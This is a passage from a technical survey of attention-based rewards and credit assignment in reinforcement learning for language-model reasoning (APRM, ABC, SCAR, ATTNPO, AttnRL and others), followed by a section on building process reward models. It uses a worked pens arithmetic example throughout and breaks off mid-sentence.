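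The training labels come only from the final answers. The language model samples several chains for a question, and an automatic check marks each one as correct or incorrect. For a correct chain with score $s^+$ and an incorrect one with score $s^-$, the loss is

$$\max\left(0,\ 0.2 - (s^+ - s^-)\right)$$

If the scores are 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and it is zero when the gap is at least 0.2. A second loss, with a weight of 0.05, trains APRM to give a correct chain a lower score after the trainer deletes or reorders entries in the chain's attention map or adds noise to it.

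Despite its name, APRM does not score individual steps. It gives one score per chain, which training adds to the advantage of every token. In a group of $G$ chains, token $t$ of chain $i$ gets

$$A_{i,t} = A_{i,t}^{\text{base}} + b \left( s_i - \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} s_j \right)$$

where $A_{i,t}^{\text{base}}$ is the usual advantage from the outcome reward, and $b$ is 0.1 to 0.3 depending on the model and training method. If all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong, the method sets the second term to zero. This avoids the problem in the physics study, where small differences in attention could control the whole update.

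In the earlier group of eight attempts at the pens problem, GRPO gave +1.73 to every token of the two chains that reached the correct answer, one with a detour and one with two mistakes that cancel. Suppose APRM scores them 0.5 and 0.1, the group's average is −0.2, and $b$ is 0.3. The chain with the detour then gets +1.94 and the chain with the mistakes gets +1.82. This ranking is sensible, but the faulty step 4 × 12 = 46 is now reinforced more than it was with the outcome reward alone.

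APRM's training did not directly teach it this ranking. The chain with cancelling mistakes counts as correct, so the loss pushes its score above that of every wrong chain, including one with a single slip at the end. APRM still seems to learn something about the quality of reasoning. Han and colleagues asked another language model to rate reasoning from 0 to 10. Among chains with correct answers, these ratings correlated with APRM's scores at 0.40 for one model and 0.36 for the other. The correlation with length was close to zero.

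### Does APRM need the attention?

To test whether APRM uses attention, Han and colleagues shuffled the attention map and left the hidden states unchanged. They measured how often APRM ranked a correct chain above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Language model and training of APRM | Real attention | Shuffled attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, both losses | 78.6% | 62.5% |
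| 1.7 billion parameters, without the second loss | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, both losses | 85.3% | 75.7% |

Shuffling clearly hurts APRM when it is trained with both losses, but the second loss trains it to give lower scores to damaged attention maps, including reordered ones. Without that loss, shuffling makes almost no difference, and APRM still ranks 76.4% of pairs correctly. The hidden states therefore seem to contain most of the useful information, and real attention adds about 2 points in this comparison.

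A comparison of designs on a third model, with 2 billion parameters, suggests that attention contributes more. The full APRM ranked 91.9% of mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 84.4% for a network of about the same size that read only hidden states. That network also lacked the grouping into concepts, so attention may not account for the whole gap. Removing only the graph network from APRM lowered accuracy by 1 point. Han and colleagues did not compare APRM with a scorer that reads the chain's text, although their title suggests that comparison.

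They also give a mathematical argument for looking inside the model. Let $W$ be an attention head's table of weights and $V$ its table of value vectors, so that the head's output is $WV$. Value vectors have a fixed number of dimensions, commonly around 128. Once the text has more tokens than that number plus one, there are always different weights $W'$ for which

$$W'V = WV$$

If two sets of attention weights give the same head output, everything the model computes from that output is also the same. The difference between the weights can't affect the answer, so a reward should not distinguish between them. The proof is therefore a better argument for caution about attention weights than for Han and colleagues' conclusion that text can hide differences in reasoning. It agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding that very different weights can give the same prediction.

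### What APRM adds to training

Han and colleagues added APRM to three policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They tested each model on four sets of mathematics problems with eight samples per problem. Accuracy averaged over the samples rose by 0.2 to 1.4 points, with a mean gain of 0.8 points. The share of problems with at least one correct sample, called pass@8, rose by 2.9 points on average.

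Much of the gain in pass@8 comes from very few problems. AIME 2025, one of four equally weighted sets, accounts for about half of the improvement in the average. It has only 30 problems, so each problem solved adds 3.3 points to its score. With GRPO on the smaller model, for example, pass@8 on AIME rose from six problems to eight.

The results also vary with the weight $b$. With $b$ at 0.1 or 0.3, the smaller model solved eight AIME problems in at least one of eight samples. At 0.2 it solved five, one fewer than without APRM. There is no obvious reason for a dip between two better settings, so random variation probably explains much of it. The paper gives no results from repeated training runs, and the tests of $b$ used the same problems as the final comparison.

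A further experiment on the 2-billion-parameter model gave somewhat larger gains. Average accuracy was 1.3 points higher with APRM than with DAPO in mathematics and 1.6 points higher in programming, and pass@8 was 4.8 and 3.0 points higher. Because APRM gave gains in every comparison, it is less likely that the whole effect is chance. The results don't show how much of the effect comes from attention, because no run trained the language model with a scorer that uses only hidden states.

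APRM's effect on response length varied. The median response became 17% shorter with one training method on the 4-billion-parameter model and 22% longer with GRPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. As training changes the language model's attention, the trainers must update APRM on new chains. This limits the risk that the model learns to exploit an outdated scorer, but adds work that a fixed answer check doesn't need.

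### Hiding parts of the chain

Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, change the model's attention to find out which parts of a chain it needs. Their method adds a trainable number $m_j$ to the raw attention score of each chain token $j$, so that the weight is proportional to

$$\exp(q_i \cdot k_j + m_j)$$

If $m_j$ is −5, the token's attention weight falls to about 0.7% of its original value, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Optimising the $m_j$ values identifies the tokens the model needs to reach its answer. Höth and colleagues turn the result into a saliency reward, which is higher when the chain of thought influences the answer, and combine it with an outcome reward in GRPO.

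This is better evidence of influence than a large attention weight, because it depends on what happens when the model can't use a token. But starting from the answer can miss steps that mattered earlier, as He and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggested. In the pens problem, the mask might keep only "13 each" and hide the 48, although the model could not have reached 13 without it.

A reward for influential text may also simply favour short chains. In a later version of the work, Höth and colleagues report that their measures of influence depend strongly on length. They therefore compared AtManRL with models trained under length penalties of different strengths, using three small language models and four benchmarks.

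The researchers inserted mistakes into chains and counted how often the answer changed. A change means the model is relying on its written steps, which helps people monitor the reasoning. The answer changed about 4 points more often with AtManRL than with length penalties that gave similar lengths. The researchers also put hints into the questions, and the chains mentioned them 5.7 to 7.7 points more often. The saliency reward thus made chains more informative about how the model reached its answer, but accuracy was about the same.

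### Following attention from the image to the answer

Some of the most detailed attention rewards come from work on images, where people can mark the region that a question is about. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used about 8,000 questions, each with a box around the relevant part of the image. The reward is the share of the image's influence on the answer that comes from inside the box.

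The researchers calculated influence by multiplying each attention weight by the token's contribution to the model's output scores, so an attention sink with a tiny value vector counts for little. To test this measure, they removed the 5% of pixels with the highest influence from images and measured how likely the model's original caption remained. With the full-image likelihood set to 100, it fell to 71, compared with 84 when they chose the pixels by raw attention.

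They also trace attention through the chain of thought. If a word in the answer gives a weight of 0.5 to a word in the chain, and that word gives 0.4 to part of the image, the path has a weight of 0.2. Adding up the weights of these paths shows how much of the image reaches the answer through the written reasoning. The same calculation would work on text, but it covers only paths with one stop in the chain. In the pens problem, the 12 from the question leads to 48, then to 39 and finally to 13. The calculation would miss this path because it has two stops.

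Gong and colleagues add this reward to rewards for accuracy and format, and report that it improves both task performance and how closely the reasoning follows the image. But because the rewards are summed, a correct answer with no influence from inside the box (1 + 0) scores the same as a wrong answer with all its influence from inside the box (0 + 1). A fair test of the attention reward must keep every other reward fixed. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) does this by retraining Saliency-R1 with the same starting weights and answer reward as its own method.

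*Faithful-MR1* (2026) gives the attention reward only when the answer is correct. It hides the image to find the words whose predictions depend on it. The model gets a fixed bonus if its attention to the image is sufficiently stronger at those words than elsewhere in the response. In the pens problem, a trainer could hide the 9 in the question, see that the prediction of 39 changes, and check attention to the 9 only at that point. Unlike CAGSR, this would not reward the model for attending to numbers while it completes a stock phrase.

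Giving the attention bonus only to correct answers also prevents a wrong chain from outscoring a correct one through attention alone. But when all eight answers in a group are wrong, none receives the bonus, so neither the attention reward nor the outcome reward provides any information on that question.

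## Using attention to divide credit among steps

CAGSR and the physics reward use attention to judge how good a response is. A more modest approach is to score the response with an answer check or a trained reward model, and use attention only to divide the credit among its tokens or steps. A wrong chain then can't earn a reward just by attending to the right numbers. The credit can still go to the wrong steps, including a mistake in a chain that reached the right answer by luck.

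### Spreading a reward model's score

This idea predates most training on long chains of thought. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed Attention Based Credit (ABC) for training on human preferences. In such training, a reward model gives each finished response one score, computed from the model's vector at the last token. ABC takes the last layer's attention from that token, averages it over heads, and rescales it so that the weights on the response's tokens sum to 1. If $\alpha_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and $r$ is the score, the token receives a reward of $\alpha_i r$.

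Suppose a reward model gives a solution to the pens problem a score of −2 because its last sentence contains the error 39 ÷ 3 = 14. If the three sentences have attention shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are −1.0, −0.6 and −0.4. The first two sentences get negative rewards even though they are correct. This happens because attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score, which Chan and colleagues list as a limitation.

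Before subtracting a baseline, PPO then credits each sentence with the sum of its own reward and the rewards of later sentences. The totals are −2.0, −1.0 and −0.4, so the last sentence, which contains the only mistake, is penalised least.

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC cannot change which policy is best, because it is a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential for a partial response is the part of the score already paid out:

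$$\Phi(s_t) = r \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i$$

Each token's reward is the change in this potential. A finished response has potential $r$, rather than 0 as in the earlier shaping example, so adding the token rewards to the original score doubles every response's total and keeps the ranking the same. ABC can also replace the original score with the token rewards, which makes the total exactly $r$.

The proof has a weak point. Because the attention weights and the score both come from the finished response, a partial response with several possible endings has no single potential. Chan and colleagues define the potential using the completion that the model would write, which is fixed under greedy decoding, but PPO samples its responses. In the example, the division affects the score and therefore also the rewards of the earlier sentences, yet PPO leaves those earlier rewards out when it calculates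 the division's credit. The total reward is unchanged, but the update for a single token can be biased.

In experiments, ABC sped up training on short texts. The average reward during training, on a different scale for each task, was:

| Task | Score at the end only | Score spread evenly | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of online posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
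| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC reached the best reward of ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, spreading the score evenly across tokens gave 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit there came from rewarding every token rather than from the attention weights. When Chan and colleagues used the attention of the model that writes the reviews instead of the reward model's, the method did about as well as ordinary training. None of the tasks involved a chain of reasoning.

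### Credit that collects on the last tokens

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how ABC divided credit within a film review that begins "While some scenes were initially disturbing to sit through" and ends by praising a "powerful and moving story". ABC gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important words near the start. This single example does not show how often this happens. When it does, ABC has little effect, because putting almost all the reward on the last tokens is nearly the same as giving one score at the end.

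Their alternative uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Here, the players are the pieces of the response. The value $v(S)$ of a set of pieces $S$ is the reward model's score when all the other pieces are blank. The Shapley value of a piece is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the pieces could join.

Suppose "disturbing to sit through" alone scores −2, "moving story" alone scores 4, and the two together score 3. The first piece changes the score by −2 if it is added first and by 3 − 4 = −1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −1.5. The second piece adds 4 or 5, so its value is 4.5. The values add up to the full score of 3, but the first is negative, and ABC does not allow negative values.

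$N$ pieces can form $2^N$ sets. Cao and colleagues use phrases or sentences as pieces instead of tokens. They also use an approximation that needs a number of scores proportional to $N^2$. A language model judging pairs of outputs preferred SCAR's to ABC's in 60.3% of cases for summaries and 54.9% for answers to instructions.

The method needs a scorer that works on incomplete text, and Cao and colleagues note that an answer check may not be suitable. In the pens problem, the check returns 1 whenever the text includes the last sentence, which contains "13 each", and 0 otherwise. The last sentence therefore gets a Shapley value of 1 and the other two get 0. To credit the multiplication, the trainer would have to blank it out and have the model rewrite the rest of the chain.

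### Local and global heads

More recent methods use the attention weights of the model that writes the chain. The preplan-and-anchor method of Li, Dong and colleagues first sorts attention heads by how far back they attend. For each head, it multiplies every attention weight by the distance between the two tokens, adds up the products for each token of the response, and averages the sums. It classes the 30% of heads with the shortest average distance as local and the 30% with the longest as global.

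An idle head that puts most of its attention on the first token has a very long average attention distance, so it counts as global. Including it lowers every later token's score but doesn't change their order much, because it gives little attention to any of them.

The first metric, windowed average attention distance (WAAD), measures how far the local heads look back when the model processes token $t$. If $a^{\text{loc}}_{ts}$ is the attention from token $t$ to token $s$, averaged over the local heads, then

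$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} a^{\text{loc}}_{ts} \min(t-s,\ W)$$

where $W$ caps the distance at 10 tokens. Suppose that at "Giving", in the second sentence of the pens solution, the local heads put half their weight on the previous token and half on a token 20 places back. WAAD is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. At the next word, "away", they put 0.9 on the previous token and 0.1 on a token 20 places back, and WAAD drops to 1.9. A high value followed by a drop marks the start of a new phrase, and the method calls the token there a preplan token.

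The second metric, future attention influence (FAI), is the average attention that token $s$ receives from later tokens in the global heads:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|T_s|} \sum_{t \in T_s} a^{\text{glob}}_{ts}$$

In training, $T_s$ contains the response tokens between 10 and 100 places after $s$. The anchors are the tokens with high FAI, often definitions, decisions or intermediate results. The lower limit of 10 excludes attention from nearby tokens, but in a terse chain it can exclude too much. In the pens solution, the 39 comes six words after the 48, so FAI would not count the subtraction's use of the 48.

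In the "preplan-and-anchor" pattern, the model looks back to start a phrase and then writes an anchor. In 70 grade-school problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks fell on or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9% expected by chance, so nearly half of the anchors did not fit the pattern.

In the token-replacement test described earlier, the researchers forced the model to write each of its most likely candidates at a chosen position and then continue with greedy decoding. In 87% of trials, replacing a high-FAI token changed the text more than replacing a low-FAI one. But the average difference was modest, and the researchers did not match the two groups for the model's uncertainty. When a position has several plausible candidates, the chain can change direction in more ways, regardless of how much attention that position later receives.

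### Three ways to move the credit

Li, Dong and colleagues multiply the GRPO advantage of each token by a factor $\gamma_t$, which is 1.5 for selected tokens and 1 for the rest. They tried three ways of selecting tokens:

- Local-chunk credit selects the tokens where WAAD changes most from one token to the next.
- Global-anchor credit selects the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI.
- Coupled rhythm credit starts from the same anchors but moves part of the bonus from some of them to the preplan token just before. It does this when nearby text largely determined the anchor, since the model's real choice then came earlier.

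In the group of eight attempts with two correct answers, selected tokens in the correct chains would get 1.5 × 1.73, or +2.60, and the others would keep +1.73. In the wrong chains, selected tokens would get −0.87 instead of −0.58. If the coupled version moved half of an anchor's bonus to its preplan token, both tokens would have a factor of 1.25.

Multiplication is better than adding an attention score to the reward in two ways. It never turns a penalty into a reward, and it changes nothing when all eight answers are right or all wrong, because the advantages are then zero. But it is not potential-based shaping, so there is no proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Its main weakness is that it can reward a wrong step. The chain with two cancelling mistakes counts as correct, and later steps depend on the faulty 46, so the 46 could well be an anchor and receive +2.60. Li, Dong and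 colleagues acknowledge that their method does not assess whether individual steps are correct.

They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Tokens with extra credit | 4B, limit of 1,024 tokens | 8B, limit of 1,024 tokens | 4B, limit of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1% | 39.4% | 44.8% |
| Random | 37.1% | 39.6% | 44.7% |
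| Most uncertain | 37.2% | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| Global-anchor | 38.2% | 42.1% | 47.1% |
| Local-chunk | 38.6% | 41.3% | 47.2% |
| Coupled rhythm | 39.2% | 43.2% | 47.3% |

The row for random tokens is a control, and it shows that larger updates alone do not explain the gains. On a number puzzle, coupled credit raised accuracy from 52.6% to 63.1%, while random selection reached 55.0%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, training with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter step scorer reached 41.0% in mathematics, about two points below coupled credit.

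Reversing the selection gives further evidence that the rankings are informative. When the 8-billion-parameter model got extra credit on the 40% of tokens with the lowest coupled scores, its average fell to 32.5%, well below plain GRPO, while random selection caused no such drop.

The results depend heavily on the settings. Selecting 20% of tokens instead of 40% cut the gain from 3.8 points to 1.2, and selecting 60% cut it to 0.8. The published method reads five layers from the middle third of the network. With layers from the whole network instead, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.1%, two points below GRPO. The researchers compared these settings on the same five benchmarks they used for their main results, so the best settings may be partly tuned to those benchmarks.

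Because fast software discards the attention weights, the method needs the extra forward pass described earlier. FAI also depends on later tokens, so the trainer can compute it only after the response finishes. For the smaller model, the extra pass added 1.6 seconds to a 72-second training step at the short limit and 10 seconds to a 300-second step at the long one.

### Removing redundant steps

Attention can also help shorten chains of thought. An ordinary length penalty lowers the reward for a long correct response, which discourages all its steps equally, including the necessary ones. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to direct the penalty at redundant steps.

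They worked with reasoning models that first think at length and then write a short solution. The researchers took correct responses to 300 fairly easy questions and had three large language models label each thinking step as essential or redundant. They kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each head, they then scored every step by the attention it received from the final solution:

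$$S_k = \frac{1}{|s_k|} \sum_{m \in F} \sum_{n \in s_k} a_{mn}$$

Here $s_k$ is the set of tokens in step $k$, $F$ is the set of tokens in the final solution, and $a_{mn}$ is the attention from token $m$ to token $n$. Most heads did no better than chance at ranking essential steps above redundant ones. A few, which the paper calls key-focus heads, ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly, and the best reached 95% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter one. This is further evidence against averaging over all heads, as CAGSR does. The heads' roles also stayed stable during training, with correlations above 0.85 between checkpoints.

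ATTNPO averages the scores of the three best heads and compares each step with the threshold

$$p^2\, \frac{|F|}{|o|}$$

where $|o|$ is the length of the whole response and $p$ is the share of sampled answers to that question that were correct. The fraction is roughly the score a step would have if the final solution spread its attention evenly over the response. Hard questions have a small $p$ and thus a low threshold, so fewer of their steps count as redundant.

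The rules apply only to correct responses. If the advantage is positive, a step below the threshold gets a smaller share of it. If the advantage is negative because the response was too long, steps above the threshold get no penalty. If $p$ is 0.75 and the final solution takes up 100 of 1,000 tokens, the threshold is 0.056. In the smaller model, a step with half that score keeps 28% of a positive advantage. The paper describes a schedule that starts this reduction later on hard questions. The printed condition does the opposite, since the reduction starts only when the completed share of training exceeds $p$.

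The fairest comparison is with the same length penalty without attention:

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 54.5% | 8,005 |
| 1.5B, length penalty | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| 1.5B, ATTNPO | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| 7B, before training | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| 7B, length penalty | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| 7B, ATTNPO | 73.1% | 2,922 |

Using attention in ATTNPO made responses 23% and 31% shorter than the length penalty alone did, and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 and 0.6 points. The 7.3-point accuracy gain over the untrained small model comes from the outcome reward, and training with the length penalty alone gains slightly more from that reward.

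### Choosing where to branch

Dividing credit by attention alone is risky, as the faulty 46 shows. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using attention only to choose where to sample more text. In its method, AttnRL, the model writes several responses, and the trainer splits them into steps at blank lines. For each head in each layer, the trainer adds up the attention a step receives from steps at least four places later. The step's score is the largest of these sums. AttnRL then takes the 20% of steps with the highest scores and samples new continuations from the two earliest.

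The continuations form a tree, and the value $V$ of a point in the tree is the share of completed chains below it that are correct. The advantage of a step is

$$\frac{[V(\text{step}) - V(\text{question})] + [V(\text{step}) - V(\text{parent})]}{\sqrt{L}}$$

where the parent is the previous branching point and $L$ is the number of completed chains below the step. AttnRL takes this formula from an earlier method, TreeRL.

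Suppose the pens problem has eight completed chains. Four begin with a wrong product and all fail. The other four begin with the correct product, 48. Two of these continue with 48 − 9 = 39 and succeed, and two continue with 48 − 9 = 41 and fail. The question has a value of 0.25 and the correct multiplication has a value of 0.50, so the multiplication gets (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = +0.25. The correct subtraction gets (0.75 + 0.50)/√2 = +0.88, and the wrong one gets (−0.25 − 0.50)/√2 = −0.53. Attention might rate both subtractions as equally important, but the credit calculated from their continuations is positive for the correct one and negative for the wrong one.

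A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with AttnRL averaged 57.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for TreeRL and 55.0% for GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 68.7%, 66.9% and 66.3%, respectively. Besides choosing branching points differently from TreeRL, AttnRL samples up to six trees for hard questions and about two for easy ones, drops some easy questions, and adjusts the batch size so that enough responses have a non-zero advantage. The comparisons measure the combined effect of these differences, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from attention.

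### Training the attention pattern directly

In all of these methods, the gradient still acts on the probabilities of tokens. *Reinforced Attention Learning* instead adds a training term for the attention weights themselves. In this method, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, take the last layer's attention from each generated token to everything before it, averaged over heads and rescaled to add up to 1. Let $p_t$ be this distribution in the current model and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ the one in the model that wrote the response. Training minimises

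$$\mathbb{E}\left[ A \cdot \text{JSD}(p_t,\ p_t^{\text{old}}) \right]$$

together with the usual GRPO loss. $A$ is the advantage of the response, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\ln 2$. If the response did well, the term keeps the attention close to what it was. If the response did badly, the term pushes the attention away. Every token shares the same advantage, so the method reinforces attention patterns without dividing credit among steps.

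The term's gradient, as given in the paper, is zero on the first update after sampling because the two distributions are then identical. The term starts to act only after other updates have moved the attention. For a good response, it resists that movement but does not strengthen a useful pattern.

Li, Qu and colleagues report consistent gains over GRPO, but only on questions about images and videos, with a 7-billion-parameter model. They developed the method because long written reasoning helped only a little on such questions and sometimes made perception worse. Finding the right part of a picture is a different skill from using the 48 in a later subtraction, so the gains are weak evidence that the method would improve chains of thought in text.

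Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, also argue for training visual attention directly. They note that rewards and per-token weights affect attention only through the output probabilities. Strengthening two such signals did not bring larger gains on the benchmarks where models had the most room to improve in perception. Their method, GRAD, uses the visual attention of the best response in a group as a target for the weaker ones. Because the target comes from another response, the attention term can have a gradient from the first update.

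*VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to divide credit rather than as a term in the loss. It feeds the model the known correct answer and records which parts of the image the model attends to. Tokens in the model's own responses then get more credit when their visual attention resembles this reference and less when it doesn't. These adjustments sum to zero over each response. The average over six image benchmarks was 73.50, compared with 70.97 for GRPO.

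VAttnPO adds its correction to the advantage, so attention alone determines the update when all answers in a group are wrong, as it does in the physics study. In text, its single reference would have the same problem as CAGSR's fixed set of salient tokens, because each step needs different numbers.

### Does attention received measure influence?

Several of these methods assume that a step matters more if later text attends to it more. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) looks for the sentences that guide the rest of a chain, and identifies "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier tokens. Li, Dong and colleagues found that 60.8% of the peaks from receiver heads were also peaks from their own global heads, compared with 22.4% by chance. This suggests that the choice of heads does not much affect which anchors are found. However, both measures come from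 attention, so their agreement does not show that either measures influence correctly.

Deleting steps is a more direct test. Nie and colleagues took correct chains on AIME 2024, removed either the 30% of steps with the highest attention scores or the 30% with the lowest, and then had the model write its final solution. Removing the high-scoring steps lowered accuracy, but removing the low-scoring ones had little effect. Like the other tests that start from the answer, this one can miss steps that helped the model find the solution.

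Liu, Wang and colleagues intervened on attention instead of text. They set the attention to one step to zero and measured accuracy on olympiad problems. Blocking a step in the top 20% by attention score reduced accuracy more than blocking one of the others. Blocking early steps also reduced it more than blocking late ones. Because the score adds up attention from all later steps, early steps have more chances to score highly, so position may explain part of the difference between the top 20% and the rest.

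On 200 questions about images, Zheng and colleagues hid the response tokens with the strongest attention to the relevant part of the picture. To control for position, they compared the effect with that of hiding the same number of tokens at similar positions. Hiding the high-attention tokens reduced the log-probability of the original answer more, a large difference of about 0.85 to 1.01 standard deviations. This is good evidence that attention predicts influence, although it concerns a token's attention to an image rather than the attention a step receives from later text. Zheng and colleagues treat attention as a proxy, not as a causal explanation.

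A similar test for text would compare steps of the same length and position that receive different amounts of attention. It would remove each step from the partial chain and let the model continue from there, so it could detect whether a step helps the model find the answer as well as state it. This requires sampling new continuations for every step, which attention scores were meant to avoid.

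## Building a scorer for single steps

Attention weights can indicate which steps a model used, but finding a mistake such as 48 − 9 = 41 requires checking the subtraction. A process reward model is a language model trained to do this kind of checking. It reads the question and the chain so far, and gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. Building one involves dividing chains into steps, obtaining a label for each step (the hardest part), training the model to predict the labels, and testing it on new chains.

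### Training and testing

Developers usually start from a language model that is already good at mathematics. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Alibaba's Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. They split chains into steps at blank lines and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs one number. The number at the last token of a step is that step's score.

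Let $y_i$ be the label of step $i$, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, and let $r_i$ be its score. For a chain of $K$ steps, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ y_i \ln r_i + (1-y_i) \ln (1-r_i) \right]$$

Suppose the scorer gives 0.9 to the correct multiplication in a reasoning chain about pens and 0.6 to the faulty subtraction. The loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for the multiplication and −ln(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.92 for the subtraction, so the update mostly lowers the subtraction's score.

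To rank whole chains, the developer multiplies each chain's step scores or uses its lowest step score. Multiplication favours short chains. Five steps scored 0.95 each give 0.77, while twenty steps scored 0.97 each give only 0.54, although each of the twenty is more likely to be right.

One of the two common tests of a scorer is best-of-N, in which a model writes N solutions to each problem, the scorer picks one, and the tester checks that solution's final answer. This measures how useful the scorer is for choosing answers, but doesn't show whether it found any particular mistake.

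The second test, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The scorer must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) picks the first step with a score below 0.5. Scorers are graded by F1, the harmonic mean of their accuracy on solutions with an error and their accuracy on solutions without one. A scorer that finds the first wrong step in 29.8% of the flawed solutions and correctly reports no error in 86.1% of the sound ones gets 44.3 out of 100, while a scorer that never reports an error gets 0.

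Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics labelled the solutions in ProcessBench. Up to five annotators judged each solution, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which fewer than three agreed. On faulty solutions to the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the steps that experts find hardest to judge.

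### Two meanings of a label

A good label can mean that a step is valid, so that it follows from the question and the steps before it. It can also mean that a particular model is still able to reach the right answer from there. For 48 − 9 = 41 the two usually agree, since the step is invalid and rarely leads to 13. They come apart when a later step repairs the error. In this invented example, a model completes the chain eight times from the end of each step:

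| Step | Valid? | Continuations that reach 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 46 | No | 5 of 8 |
| Wait, 4 × 12 is 48 | Yes | 7 of 8 |
| 48 − 9 = 39 | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| 39 ÷ 3 = 13 | Yes | 8 of 8 |

The first step is false, so its label for validity is 0. Its label for future success is 5/8 since the model often corrects the error, perhaps because 37 pens cannot be shared equally among three friends.

The opposite happens on hard problems. A step can be valid and still leave more work than the model can reliably do. If the model succeeds from there 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight continuations will fail, making the valid step look like a mistake.

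Zhang and colleagues use "process reward model" only for models that score whether a step is valid, and call a model that scores the chance of future success a "value model". Most of the literature calls both process reward models. Both meanings are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Checking a proof requires a validity score, while potential-based shaping uses the chance of success as its potential.

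### Labels from people

The first labels came from human readers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Their definition combined the two meanings, counting a step as a major mistake if its information was incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

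They used the resulting scorer to choose among 96 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, then had people check the reasoning behind 200 correct answers. The reasoning contained a mistake in 11.4% of these with majority voting, 4.4% with a scorer trained only on final answers, and 3.5% with the step scorer. The last two figures are too noisy to tell apart.

Surprisingly, the scorer trained on answer labels matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to correct answers.

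In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels at OpenAI. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step was acceptable but made no progress. For most of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step. It is hard to define whether the steps after a mistake are valid, for example when the correct subtraction 46 − 9 = 37 follows a wrong product.

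The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current best scorer, because the scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each. In experiments with smaller models, they estimated that data selected in a similar way was as useful as 2.6 times as much randomly selected data.

Lightman and colleagues' final scorer, built on GPT-4, picked one of 1,860 solutions to each problem and was right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It did better than majority voting and a scorer trained on final answers, but that scorer had learned from different solutions. For a fairer comparison, they trained small scorers on identical solutions, with the large scorer supplying the labels. The scorers trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often than those trained on answer labels at every amount of data tested.

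The large scorer still missed subtle errors. In one problem, two people each have a bag of five differently coloured balls. The first moves a random ball into the second bag, and the second then moves a random ball back. The scorer accepted a solution that counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, but there are ten, because the second person has two balls of the matching colour to choose from.

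### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. A model completes the chain $N$ times from the end of a step, and an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 otherwise.

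Suppose a pens chain contains the mistake 48 − 9 = 41 and the model continues from three places:

| The chain so far ends with | Correct continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| She gives away 9 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 48 − 9 = 41 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The fall from 6/8 to 1/8 points to an error at the third step. The hard label doesn't show this error because one continuation corrected it.

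With only eight continuations, the estimates are rough. The standard error of 6/8 is

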